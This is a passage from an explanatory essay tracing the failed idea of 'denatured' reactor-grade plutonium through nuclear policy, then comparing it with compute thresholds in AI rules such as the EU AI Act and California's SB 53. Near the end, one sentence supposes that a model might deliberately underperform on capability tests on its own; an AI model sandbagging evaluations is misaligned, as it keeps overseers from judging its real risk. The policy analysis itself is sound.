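Jones argued that Britain could help because its military reactors were also used to test fuel for the country's new civil power stations, and this fuel stayed in the reactors for much longer. He calculated from published fuel data that by mid-1962 the plutonium in the most heavily used pieces was 20 to 23 percent plutonium-240. He also relied on Mark, who said in 1993 that the test had used plutonium with the highest plutonium-240 content available.

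Jones's account deals with the objection about the reactors and explains why the United States imported plutonium at all. If 12 percent had been enough, the Americans could have used their own 15 percent material, unless they had already committed it to something else.

But Jones shows what Britain could have supplied, and nobody has published a record of what it sent. His account also requires the test to have taken place fairly late in 1962. The US government has never said which test it was, and Jones counts 36 candidates between January and December. One of them, on 7 December, was officially a joint American and British test, which would fit his account. Mark was speaking three decades after 1962. Jones called his range "very likely" in 2013 but states it as fact in the 2018 book, without new evidence of what the device contained, so his earlier wording fits the evidence better.

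### What one explosion can show

Even an exact figure for plutonium-240 would settle less than the length of this dispute suggests. Whether the chain reaction starts too early is a matter of chance, so the same device could produce a range of yields, and the yield of a single test may have been unusually high or low. The test shows that an experienced weapon state got a nuclear explosion from one mixture of isotopes. It does not show how well a beginner would have done, and it did not use plutonium from today's power reactors, which Jones puts at the equivalent of more than 30 percent plutonium-240.

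Department of Energy officials based their conclusion that "weapons can be constructed with reactor-grade plutonium" on the 1962 test result, their data on other tests and their ability to predict yields. On this reading, the explosion checked existing calculations. A check at 15 percent would also have been useful, as Jones points out, though it would leave a longer extrapolation to modern fuel. The minimum-yield argument does not depend on the test data, which outsiders cannot examine.

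Alexander DeVolpi, a retired reactor physicist from Argonne National Laboratory, draws a different conclusion from the secrecy. The government has published exact yields for many other tests, so he infers that this one must have been "very low and disappointing". The Department of Energy (2023) does list yields for 11 tests and two other detonations in Nevada between 1962 and 1970, including one of 5.2 kilotons in November 1962. However, those shots were meant to develop explosives for civilian projects, and the government had less reason to keep their yields secret. Officials also described all 36 of Jones's candidates as "less than 20 kilotons", so the phrase doesn't suggest that they were embarrassed by this test.

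The yield may still have been disappointing. The department called it a "low yield test", although it may have meant only that the yield was below 20 kilotons. A shortfall from what the designers wanted would make little difference to a control system, provided the explosion was still in the range of a kiloton.

### What weapon states chose

No state is known to have built an arsenal from reactor-grade plutonium. This is the strongest evidence for DeVolpi's position, and he gives it great weight. He notes that many countries have had large amounts of lower-grade plutonium available at almost no extra production cost, yet the weapon states still paid for the purer kind.

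Jones agrees that a government with a choice would always take weapon-grade plutonium. But he argues that the first five weapon states had no such choice when they began. The reactors that made their first plutonium would have needed many more years to produce reactor-grade plutonium, and Hanford's failure shows how hard producing it could be. By the time power reactors had made reactor-grade plutonium plentiful, these countries already had weapon-grade plutonium. Their preference shows that weapon-grade plutonium is better, which nobody disputes, but leaves open whether reactor-grade plutonium is good enough for a weapon.

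DeVolpi also cites the two British Totem tests, held in Australia in 1953. Writing in the newsletter Physics and Society (2015), he says that Britain used reactor-grade plutonium in them and found the results unacceptable, since it never put such plutonium into its weapons. Jones calculated from how long the British reactors had been running that the plutonium could have contained at most about 4.4 percent plutonium-240, which is weapon-grade. The yields were 10 and 8 kilotons, when the British had expected about 5 and 2 to 3. Jones's argument is much stronger, and because the plutonium was weapon-grade, the Totem tests are not evidence for either side.

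### Countries without a good alternative

Jones argues that the real test comes from countries that can easily get reactor-grade plutonium but not weapons-grade plutonium. His examples are Sweden, Pakistan and India, and the evidence differs in each case.

Sweden's military wanted a hundred fairly small weapons to use against a Soviet invasion. Its planners intended to make weapon-grade plutonium, but the country's civil programme was moving towards a type of power reactor that would normally produce the reactor-grade kind. In November 1965 Torsten Magnusson, who led the weapon design work, told a conference that he expected weapons made with reactor-grade plutonium to yield about one kiloton, or perhaps a few, and called them "a probable possibility".

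This is good evidence that a competent weapons team studied the material and did not dismiss it, but it does not support Jones's stronger statement that Sweden "chose to use" reactor-grade plutonium. By Jones's own account, Sweden wound down its programme before making a final decision to build weapons, and it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty before its first large power reactor started up in 1972. DeVolpi describes the programme as using only weapon-grade material, which leaves out Magnusson's study.

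Pakistan began a weapons programme in early 1972, after losing a war with India, and signed contracts with France in 1973 and 1974 for a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel. Its only source of used fuel was KANUPP, a power reactor that ran on Canadian fuel under international safeguards. The plutonium KANUPP produced in those years contained about 23 percent plutonium-240. Making plutonium with less of this isotope would have taken about five times as much fuel, and Canada would have noticed. Jones concludes from this that Pakistan planned to break the safeguards and build weapons from reactor-grade plutonium.

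He rules out the alternatives persuasively for the 1970s, but he has no document that states the plan. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former official of the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, cites Pakistani sources who say the country would have used only its own facilities. A government might also order such a plant before deciding what to process in it. France cancelled the sale in 1978 under American pressure, and Pakistan made its first weapons from highly enriched uranium.

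The Indian case is the most speculative. When India agreed in 2006 to put its civilian nuclear facilities under international inspection, it excluded eight power reactors. An interviewer asked Anil Kakodkar, who chaired the country's Atomic Energy Commission, whether he needed more plutonium than two dedicated reactors supplied. "Yes, very clearly," he replied, and said it would come from power reactors. Jones calculated from official fuel figures that the two dedicated reactors had run so poorly that they had made only enough plutonium for about 62 weapons. A common estimate of the arsenal is 120 to 130 weapons. If that estimate is right, up to half of them may contain reactor-grade plutonium.

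But the estimate may be wrong, as Jones acknowledges, and India may have fewer weapons than people think. Other analysts have suggested that India wanted the power-reactor plutonium as fuel for a planned breeder reactor, which would turn some of it into weapon-grade plutonium. Jones thought this less likely after the breeder had been delayed for years. His figures are evidence that India has a motive to keep open the option of using this plutonium in weapons, but not that it has done so.

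### What counts as usable

DeVolpi would not accept these cases even if Jones proved all of them, because he defines a weapon more narrowly. In his view, a material qualifies only if a nation can manufacture a weapon from it, test the weapon in the field and produce it for its arsenal. He calls anything poorer "effectively demilitarized", and he says the long dispute comes down to semantic differences.

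His standard makes sense for some purposes. A nuclear force must be able to store its weapons safely, deliver them and know roughly what they will do. DeVolpi was also writing about disarmament, and wanted the United States and Russia to burn surplus weapon plutonium in power reactors. Governments with large stocks of better material have little reason to rebuild their arsenals from the plutonium that would remain, so a change in isotopes might make their cuts harder to reverse. DeVolpi quotes Mark as telling him that "you can't design around predetonation". This is compatible with Mark's published view, since a designer who cannot prevent predetonation may still get a devastating explosion.

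In 1976, eleven years after Magnusson's talk, a Swedish government committee proposed that the country extract plutonium from its power-reactor fuel. The committee offered the reassurance that this plutonium was good only for "weak and probably unreliable nuclear charges of highly questionable military value". Jones presents this as the old myth returning. But a yield of one or a few kilotons is weak by military standards, so the committee and Magnusson may have agreed about the physics, even though they drew opposite lessons from it.

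Some of the disagreement is about physics, not definitions. Günter Kessler, a retired scientist from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in Germany, calculated that plutonium from fuel left long enough in an ordinary power reactor would produce too much heat for a weapon to be technically possible. DeVolpi endorsed this result in Physics and Society. Jones considers such heat analyses flawed, and the Department of Energy concluded in a 1997 assessment that builders could manage the heat. Even if Kessler is right, the heat would rule out weapons only with plutonium from certain fuel, and a country could avoid the problem by removing the fuel sooner.

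The rest depends on who is asking. An army can be selective, but an agency that leases fuel to countries without nuclear weapons must count any material that can make a nuclear explosive, even one that no army would want. Feiveson, who had proposed denatured uranium-233 in the 1970s, and three Princeton colleagues took the broader approach in the same issue of the newsletter, counting the world's separated civilian plutonium as weapon-usable along with the military stocks.

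DeVolpi dislikes the term "weapon-usable", which he calls deliberately ambiguous. But he concedes that a new weapon state or a smaller group might in theory set off a destructive explosion with reactor-grade plutonium, and that a one-kiloton explosion would do terrible damage. He also accepts that reactor-grade plutonium needs to be safeguarded and protected to the same standards as weapon-grade plutonium.

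## What nuclear rules did with the idea after 1946

International inspectors still rely on denaturing for uranium, which they treat according to its enrichment, but they treat nearly all plutonium alike, whatever its isotopes. These rules took shape between 1957 and the early 1970s. Yet at the end of the 1970s, government ministers were still calling plutonium from power reactors a poor bomb material. West Germany had used the same argument to defend selling Brazil a plant that would extract this plutonium.

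### A rejection that few people heard

Lovins wrote in his 1980 article on power-reactor plutonium that the US Atomic Energy Commission had refuted the idea of denatured plutonium in 1952. He cited a chapter that Theodore Taylor published in 1973, not a commission document, so the date is second-hand. The date is plausible, since Taylor was designing weapons at Los Alamos in 1952 and the commission had Oppenheimer's yield estimates from 1945.

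Whatever the commission concluded, it did not explain the physics to the public. According to Jones, the government officially disclosed the trouble with plutonium-240 only in 1961, when it released a wartime history of Los Alamos that explained why people had thought plutonium could be denatured, but not why they were wrong. Jones believes that Los Alamos studied the question properly in the 1950s and 1960s, and says the results are still classified. Mark hinted at them in 1970, when he warned that the "old notion" of harmless reactor-grade plutonium had been "dangerously exaggerated".

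An official in Bonn or Tokyo who looked into denaturing in 1965 could therefore have found the hope expressed in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the hedged correction of April 1946 and a respectable reason to believe denaturing would work, but no detailed official rebuttal.

### Was Atoms for Peace built on denaturing?

In December 1953, President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace to the United Nations. He offered to share American knowledge and materials with countries that promised not to build weapons, without first putting the dangerous plants under international ownership. His speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957. The IAEA inspects nuclear material but does not own the industry, and Summerscales calls the agency a weaker version of the Atomic Development Authority.

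The Atomic Energy Act of August 1954 created a private nuclear industry and allowed more cooperation with allies (Holl, Anders and Buck, *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, 1985). Within a few years the United States had agreements with 37 nations. It also released much data on PUREX, an effective process for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Jones reports that the Chinese later called this a significant help to their weapons programme. India built its own extraction plant with help from an American company and had made plutonium metal by 1965.

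This generosity seemed to Lovins to rest on an assumption that power-reactor plutonium was, or could be made, unsuitable for bombs. A 1954 rule gives him some support, because it applied denaturing to uranium by requiring that fuel for research reactors abroad be below weapons grade. But the United States dropped that limit four years later and exported large quantities of highly enriched uranium, which, as Jones points out, nobody pretended was denatured. The government is unlikely to have done that if it thought denaturing was keeping it safe.

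In private, officials also worried about plutonium. One internal American assessment of the programme attributed the security risk to the spread of reactors and plutonium extraction rather than to the material the United States was giving away. It named Israel, Argentina and the Netherlands among the countries where a weapons capability was not a remote prospect. An early outline of inspection methods, *Report for Atomic Energy Commission*, suggested limiting most power reactors to uranium enriched to 5 percent. For plutonium, it suggested using the stray neutrons from plutonium-240, the isotope that was supposed to make plutonium safe, to help inspectors track the material.

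Sokolski offers a different explanation, that American planners of the 1950s worried about a much larger threat than a few stolen bombs. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, estimated that 100 atomic bombs delivered on American targets would seriously damage the country. Because planners expected about half of any Soviet bombs to miss, they treated a Soviet stockpile of 200 as the danger point. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) says they expected the Soviets to reach it by the middle of 1954. In January 1953 a State Department panel thought that ruining the American economy beyond recovery might take anywhere from 600 to 15,000 bombs. The plutonium in a customer's reactor looked trivial compared with arsenals of this size.

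Sokolski's best evidence is a statement by Harold Stassen, who represented the United States in disarmament talks. In March 1957 Stassen accepted that a government might hide enough material from inspectors for twenty, forty or even fifty bombs. He thought this tolerable because other countries' weapons would deter that government from using them. Stassen seems to have had armed rivals in mind, so his statement is weaker evidence about exports to countries with no bombs. Still, unlike a belief in denaturing, the fear of a knockout blow can account for the exports of highly enriched uranium.

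Lovins similarly thought that many signatories of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, had the supposed harmlessness of power-reactor plutonium in mind when they agreed to it. That may be true of some of them, but he acknowledged that the treaty's text does not distinguish between plutonium from power reactors and plutonium from military ones. If the negotiators had been relying on denaturing, they would have had an obvious reason to exempt the kind they thought safer, and they did not. The belief probably made some governments more comfortable with the treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology, but it is much harder to show that they would have refused the treaty without it.

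### How inspectors count

The IAEA's founding statute lists plutonium-239 as a material subject to control, with no exception for mixtures. Olli Heinonen, who once ran the agency's inspections, explains in his foreword to Jones that any plutonium containing plutonium-239 therefore falls under the rules. The standard inspection agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the agency approved in 1971, added one exemption based on isotopes. A country can ask the agency to exempt plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238, a heat-producing isotope used to power spacecraft.

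The same agreement contains a formula that shows how differently the agency treats the two elements. It measures material in "effective kilograms", which help to decide how often inspectors visit. For plutonium, the number of effective kilograms is simply the mass. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it is

E = *m* × *x*²

where *m* is the mass in kilograms and *x* is the enrichment as a fraction. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent counts as 0.81 effective kilograms. At 20 percent it counts as 0.04, and at 4.5 percent, typical of power-reactor fuel, as 0.002. Diluting weapon uranium to reactor fuel thus makes each kilogram count for 400 times less, while adding plutonium-240 to plutonium makes no difference.

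The agency also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, based on roughly how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb components.

| Material | Detection goal |
|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium or plutonium in fresh form | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium or plutonium in used fuel | Three months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | One year |

These basic goals, which the agency adjusts for some countries, are a version of the timely warning that the consultants wanted in 1946. The goal is a month for plutonium and about a year for low-enriched uranium, which is the warning time the consultants had hoped for. A country with a large enough centrifuge plant could work faster than that with low-enriched uranium. The period for used fuel is longer than for plutonium because the fuel's intense radioactivity makes its plutonium difficult to extract,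 not because of plutonium-240.

This split fits the physics, since enough uranium-238 makes an explosion impossible, while plutonium-240 only makes a weapon less reliable. Plutonium-238 is exempt because of the heat it produces. The weakest part of the scheme is the 20 percent boundary for uranium, which some weapons physicists consider too high.

Some people have asked the agency to put reactor-grade plutonium in a separate category with lighter inspection, because they consider the material harmless and the current effort wasted. Heinonen writes that the agency's staff consulted the nuclear-weapon states and did not think the change prudent. He takes this as a tacit admission that the material can be used in weapons. The weapon states did not publish their reasons, but their advice is still some evidence because they had the test data.

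But the rules dropped only the premise about plutonium. They still let nations hold the material, which the premise had been meant to justify. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons may extract plutonium, store it and use it as fuel, provided inspectors can account for it. Heinonen thinks the inspectors would probably notice if a large amount of used fuel went missing, but he is less confident that they would find secret plants. A country can also withdraw from the treaty and use the plutonium it already has. North Korea did this, and tested a weapon three years after withdrawing.

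### The 1970s

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The explosion showed that a country could build a nuclear explosive with civilian help, though it did not test denaturing, because the reactor could produce plutonium with little plutonium-240. The means of extracting plutonium were also spreading. Japan had bought an extraction plant from France in 1971, Pakistan had a similar French contract, and in 1975 West Germany agreed to sell one to Brazil.

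The danger of these sales depended partly on whether plutonium from power reactors would work in a bomb. The Germans said that weapon-grade plutonium could contain no more than 2 percent plutonium-240, a limit almost no power reactor would meet in normal use. Jones found that American weapon plutonium had passed 2 percent in 1949, reached 5.5 percent in 1951 and settled at 6 percent in 1959. The American government knew the German figure was wrong but did not say so publicly, presumably because the facts were secret.

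In September 1976 an outside research group called Pan Heuristics, led by Albert Wohlstetter, came across two declassified memoranda from 1945. One of them gave the minimum yield of the Nagasaki design as about a kiloton. When the Energy Research and Development Administration, which then ran the weapons laboratories, learned that Wohlstetter planned to publish the figures, it first tried to reclassify them. It could not, so in November it sent Selden and Mark to give the briefings that rejected denatured plutonium. Jones belonged to Wohlstetter's group and may overstate its importance, but the dates support his account.

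President Ford had already announced on 28 October 1976, a few days before the election, that the United States would put off commercial reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used power-reactor fuel) until the world could manage the risk that it would spread nuclear weapons. In April 1977 President Carter deferred it indefinitely. Jones credits the Pan Heuristics analysis with this change, but Ford made his announcement before the November briefings, and Washington had been worried about India's test for two years. Idaho National Laboratory records that Carter and many of his staff saw civilian nuclear energy as a way to make weapons illicitly, and mentions Taylor's warnings about how easily someone could divert material.

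The new policy had mixed results abroad. France and West Germany never completed the sales to Pakistan and Brazil. Jones thinks the disclosures, including the 1977 announcement of the test with reactor-grade plutonium, added to the pressure on both countries. But Japan's plant opened in 1981, and France and Britain continued to extract plutonium on a large scale.

Carter also persuaded other governments to join an International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, in which experts from more than forty countries compared ways of running reactors and handling their fuel between October 1977 and February 1980. The Americans hoped that it would discourage the use of plutonium fuel, but the participants would not rank one fuel cycle as safer than the rest for all countries and all times. They found that technical fixes, such as leaving plutonium mixed with other materials, could do a lot to prevent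 theft but only a little to stop a government from making weapons, because a government has the plants, staff and time to undo them. This counts strongly against denaturing, which the consultants of 1946 had wanted as a restraint on governments. Uranium was the exception, because the study also endorsed the 20 percent limit.

### "Proliferation-resistant" fuel

The idea came back in 2006, when President George W. Bush's administration proposed the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. The United States and a few other countries would supply fuel to the rest, take back the used fuel and recycle it. American engineers were developing recycling processes that would always keep plutonium mixed with some of the other heavy elements in used fuel, such as neptunium, americium and curium. Supporters called the mixture proliferation-resistant.

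In one respect this was a weaker barrier than the denaturing of 1946, because a chemist can separate all three of these elements from plutonium. Neptunium is a particularly odd additive because it can itself be used in a weapon. The proposal relied mostly on making the mixture hotter and more radioactive, and so harder for thieves to handle.

Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and other American laboratories examined how useful these mixtures would be in a weapon and found that none of the processes justified weaker inspection or lighter guarding. Another study by several national laboratories, finished in 2009, found that the new processes improved modestly on PUREX, mainly against terrorists and other non-state groups. A government that owned the plant could change how it ran and extract purer plutonium. The international evaluation had reached much the same conclusion nearly thirty years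 earlier. The Obama administration cancelled the American part of the scheme in 2009.

The latest American plan does not rely on such a claim. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to offer surplus plutonium from the weapons programme to companies as reactor fuel, and to stop most of the work on diluting it for burial in New Mexico. That October the department invited companies to apply. The plan's supporters want fuel for new types of reactor while suitable enriched uranium is scarce. They can also point out that the United States already has thousands of weapons, so giving its own companies plutonium does not create a new nuclear power.

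Senator Edward Markey and two members of the House of Representatives objected in September 2025 that the plan would put weapon-usable material into commercial hands, contrary to decades of American policy, and that it made little economic sense. The government had already abandoned a similar project on economic grounds in 2018, when the costs of a half-built plant in South Carolina for turning surplus weapon plutonium into fuel had multiplied. The security objection is partly about theft, because fresh plutonium fuel is not very radioactive and, Jones calculates, a single reload for a large reactor can contain enough plutonium for more than a hundred weapons. American diplomats would also find it harder to talk other countries out of using such fuel while their own government was supplying the plutonium to make it.

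### How long the belief lasted

Lovins wrote that ministers or prime ministers in at least three technologically advanced countries had "vigorously asserted" in 1978 and 1979 that power-reactor plutonium was much worse for bombs. That was about 33 years after the twelve Manhattan Project scientists published their correction. He suggested this was because some of the ministers' experts did not know better, some dismissed American statements as exaggerated or politically motivated, and some who did know were never asked. In other cases, he thought, advisers who did not understand the physics had garbled good advice before it reached the minister.

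The suspicion of American motives was understandable, because Washington had kept the evidence secret for decades and then released it just as it was trying to stop its allies' exports. The correction that the State Department (1946) had published was also hard to rely on, because it was hedged and did not identify plutonium as the problem.

After the secrecy ended, the belief survived for commercial reasons. Jones blames the part of the nuclear industry that wanted to sell or burn plutonium fuel and would have faced restrictions if governments had treated it as bomb material. In 1993 Tokio Kanoh, a director of the Tokyo Electric Power Company, compared making a bomb from civil plutonium to "building a plane with iron". Jones also finds traces of the belief in the July 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which required Iran to redesign its Arak reactor so that it would not normally make weapon-grade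 plutonium. President Obama described weapons-grade plutonium as a raw material "necessary for a nuclear bomb". But the agreement also required Iran to send the reactor's used fuel abroad and not to extract plutonium for fifteen years, so it did not depend on the plutonium's isotopic composition.

The delay is shorter if counted from November 1976, when American officials first openly explained why denaturing plutonium fails. By that count, the ministers Lovins criticised were two or three years behind, and Kanoh was almost seventeen years behind.

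## AI rules that draw the line by computing power

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) draw lessons for AI from the nuclear plans of the 1940s and single out denaturing as a mistake. They argue that a technology is easier to control when its dangerous uses can be cleanly separated from its productive ones. In their view, the consultants gambled on a "speculative technical fix" to provide that separation, and could plausibly have foreseen that it would fail. Oppenheimer's yield estimates of July 1945 support them on plutonium. But in a footnote they dismiss denaturing as technically impossible, which is wrong for uranium diluted far enough.

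### What AI researchers have taken from 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the nuclear case is a single historical example and that AI differs from it in important ways. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments funded and controlled early nuclear work. Much AI research is public, and newcomers can enter the field more easily. AI's dangers are harder to see than those of a bomb, and governments would find it harder to check what a rival was doing. Additional nuclear weapons add little to a country's strength once it can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being an advantage.

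Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many of their arguments do not require AI to be like nuclear technology. A failed nuclear policy can be a useful warning even if nobody would copy it. Hatz does not mention denaturing, and Zaidi and Dafoe discuss it without applying it to a specific AI rule, so comparing denaturing with such a rule goes beyond both works.

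The most common comparison is between nuclear materials and computer chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training an AI model to enriching uranium, because both need an input that is hard to produce and that governments might therefore control. It also notes that chips, unlike uranium, do the work rather than being transformed by it, and that they give off no radiation for border guards to detect.

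*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) distinguishes between assumptions behind nuclear inspection that were false from the start and those that were true at first but not for long. An example of the first kind is the belief that intelligence agencies would reliably find secret plants, which they failed to do in Iraq. The distinction also applies to denaturing. Denaturing plutonium could never have worked, while the delay expected from denatured uranium was a reasonable assumption until centrifuges spread.

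David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to choose the right rules. By the time they understand the harms, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1946 an international body could have taken charge of all future power reactors without closing any plants. Thirty years later, several countries had bought or ordered plants to extract plutonium. Collingridge favoured making decisions that governments could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong, rather than waiting.

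### The two lines and what they assume

Lawmakers in the European Union and California now face this dilemma with AI. Like the consultants, they have classified a new technology by something officials can measure, so that the rules do not depend on what its owners intend. Their measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

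Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 5,000 A100s would need ten or eleven weeks to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and in practice longer, because no training run keeps every chip fully busy.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and the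 number of its users.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the line ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above that line must publish information about each new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

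Both laws assume that training compute roughly tracks danger. Heim and Koessler break this assumption into three steps. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors predicting text, models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. They accept that each step is imperfect, which makes compute "only a very crude proxy" for risk. If, for example, each step had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

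The link between computing power and ability may also vary between kinds of model. Biden's order set a separate line of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether that made sense. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and their abilities depend much more on the quality of their data. A threshold that works for chatbots may therefore be of little use to officials judging a protein-design tool.

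Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. In mid-2024 the lower threshold covered the most advanced models, and the higher one was above every model officially reported. In this respect the thresholds resemble the official 20 percent limit on uranium enrichment, which rested partly on what suited reactor designers, more than the 6 percent level below which physics prevents uranium from exploding.

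### What has strained the assumption

A model also uses computation after training, each time it answers a question. It can work through a problem in many written steps, or produce several answers and keep the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that these methods can greatly change how risky a model is without adding to its training compute, so current thresholds don't capture the change.

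Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, went further in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He argued that if companies quickly shifted computation from training models to running them for customers, they would derail regulation based on training compute. He was less sure what would happen if they used the extra computation in-house to help train their next models. The EU's rules would cover some of that in-house use, because the preamble to the AI Act counts the computation used to generate artificial training data.

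Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP could perform like an unimproved model trained with 10²⁵. They argue that small models are still unlikely to jump ahead by several generations, because developers improve large models in the same way. They also recommend counting only the main training run, since later training usually added about 1 percent to the total and, in the largest typical case they knew of, about 14 percent. Both laws count later training too, which has since proved the better choice.

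In September 2025 the research group Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the stronger model. OpenAI had apparently gained more from training a smaller model further than it would have from building a bigger one. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an early defence of thresholds, had relied on the claim that the leading language models were consistently those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is an exception, though Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary. Based on that finding, an official who ranked the two models by compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, but the finding does not mean that GPT-5 fell below either legal line.

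Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with far less compute, and may stay below the threshold. Counting the compute used to generate artificial training data only partly closes this gap. If another company owns the large model, the developer of the small one would apparently have to count the compute that produced the answers, but not the much larger amount used to train the large model.

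The most predictable problem for these rules is that researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. If they reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that needs *C* today will need *C* / *gᵗ* after *t* years. If *g* is 3, an ability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, in two years, which is well below the EU's line.

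Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 to about 60 times, partly because definitions differ. Heim and Koessler point out that researchers have not agreed on how to measure performance, or on whether to measure it before or after the improvements that follow the main training run. The middle row of the table is only an illustration.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
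|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 12 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | Just under 7 months |

The last column shows how much warning a threshold might give. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's rules cover that model, so officials can prepare until other developers can reproduce the ability below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. That gives them about two years at the slowest rate in the table and about half a year at the fastest. This is a kind of timely warning, and like the delay the consultants expected from denatured uranium, it shrinks as technology improves.

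Falling costs also bring in more developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million. If the computation needed for the same ability fell threefold each year, the cost after two years would be less than $800,000 at unchanged prices. If the computation available per dollar also kept doubling every 2.1 years, as they report it has for AI chips, the cost would be about $400,000.

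Fixed thresholds also cover more and more models. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of one model that had officially crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, and a few more that probably had. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have crossed it by the end of 2028, and that 81 will have crossed 10²⁶. Many of these will probably be ordinary by then. Regulators could therefore have to examine harmless large models while missing dangerous ones trained with less computing power.

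### A filter or a measure of risk?

The best-known critic of the thresholds is Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language-model company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a given threshold is right. The policies that adopted 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ did not justify those figures, and she notes that some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, already increase with size in much smaller models. She also thinks vague rules for counting operations encourage companies to game them.

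Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. She gives examples of small models beating much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), beating Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But the laws set limits on computation, not size, and developers can train a small model on far more text. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word in the training text, Falcon took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama about 7 × 10²³. Falcon was therefore more than twenty times larger but used only about five times as much compute. Llama still performed better with much less compute, which supports her point, but less strongly than the difference in size suggests.

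Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, agree with Hooker that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they defend it as a first filter. A threshold picks out the few models that deserve a closer look, and tests of what those models can do should then determine which precautions are necessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not directly determine high-stakes decisions.

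Compute has practical advantages as a filter that the alternatives lack. A company can estimate it before training starts, so it can take precautions against theft from the start. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. And a developer using a given method cannot cut compute without making the model worse. Tests of ability measure something closer to what regulators care about, but they require a finished model and a lot of work. A developer might also deliberately make the model underperform, or the model might even do so on its own.

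This defence answers much of Hooker's criticism, because a filter can be crude if something better follows it. Compute thresholds also differ from denaturing in this respect. The consultants would have relied on their test to lease nations large amounts of bomb material, whereas a model that crosses the EU's line only gets more scrutiny. If the model proves harmless, the company has lost some time and money.

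But the defence applies only to models that the filter catches. A dangerous model below the line may never undergo the tests meant to make up for compute being a crude measure of risk. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. The GPT-5 case and the higher estimates of efficiency gains make a gradual change less certain than it seemed in 2024. The EU has some protection because the Commission can classify a model below the line as risky, though officials would first have to notice it. California's definition of a frontier model depends on compute alone.

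Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year to a percentile of newly released models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but by itself it would not help with efficiency gains. If most companies trained larger models the following year, the threshold would rise, and a model that had needed scrutiny before would no longer receive it, even though it was no safer.

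### Who can move the line

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to provide ways to change the numbers or replace the measure. The consultants had similarly warned in 1946 that their line would move but, unlike the two AI laws, did not settle who would redraw it.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
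|---|---|---|
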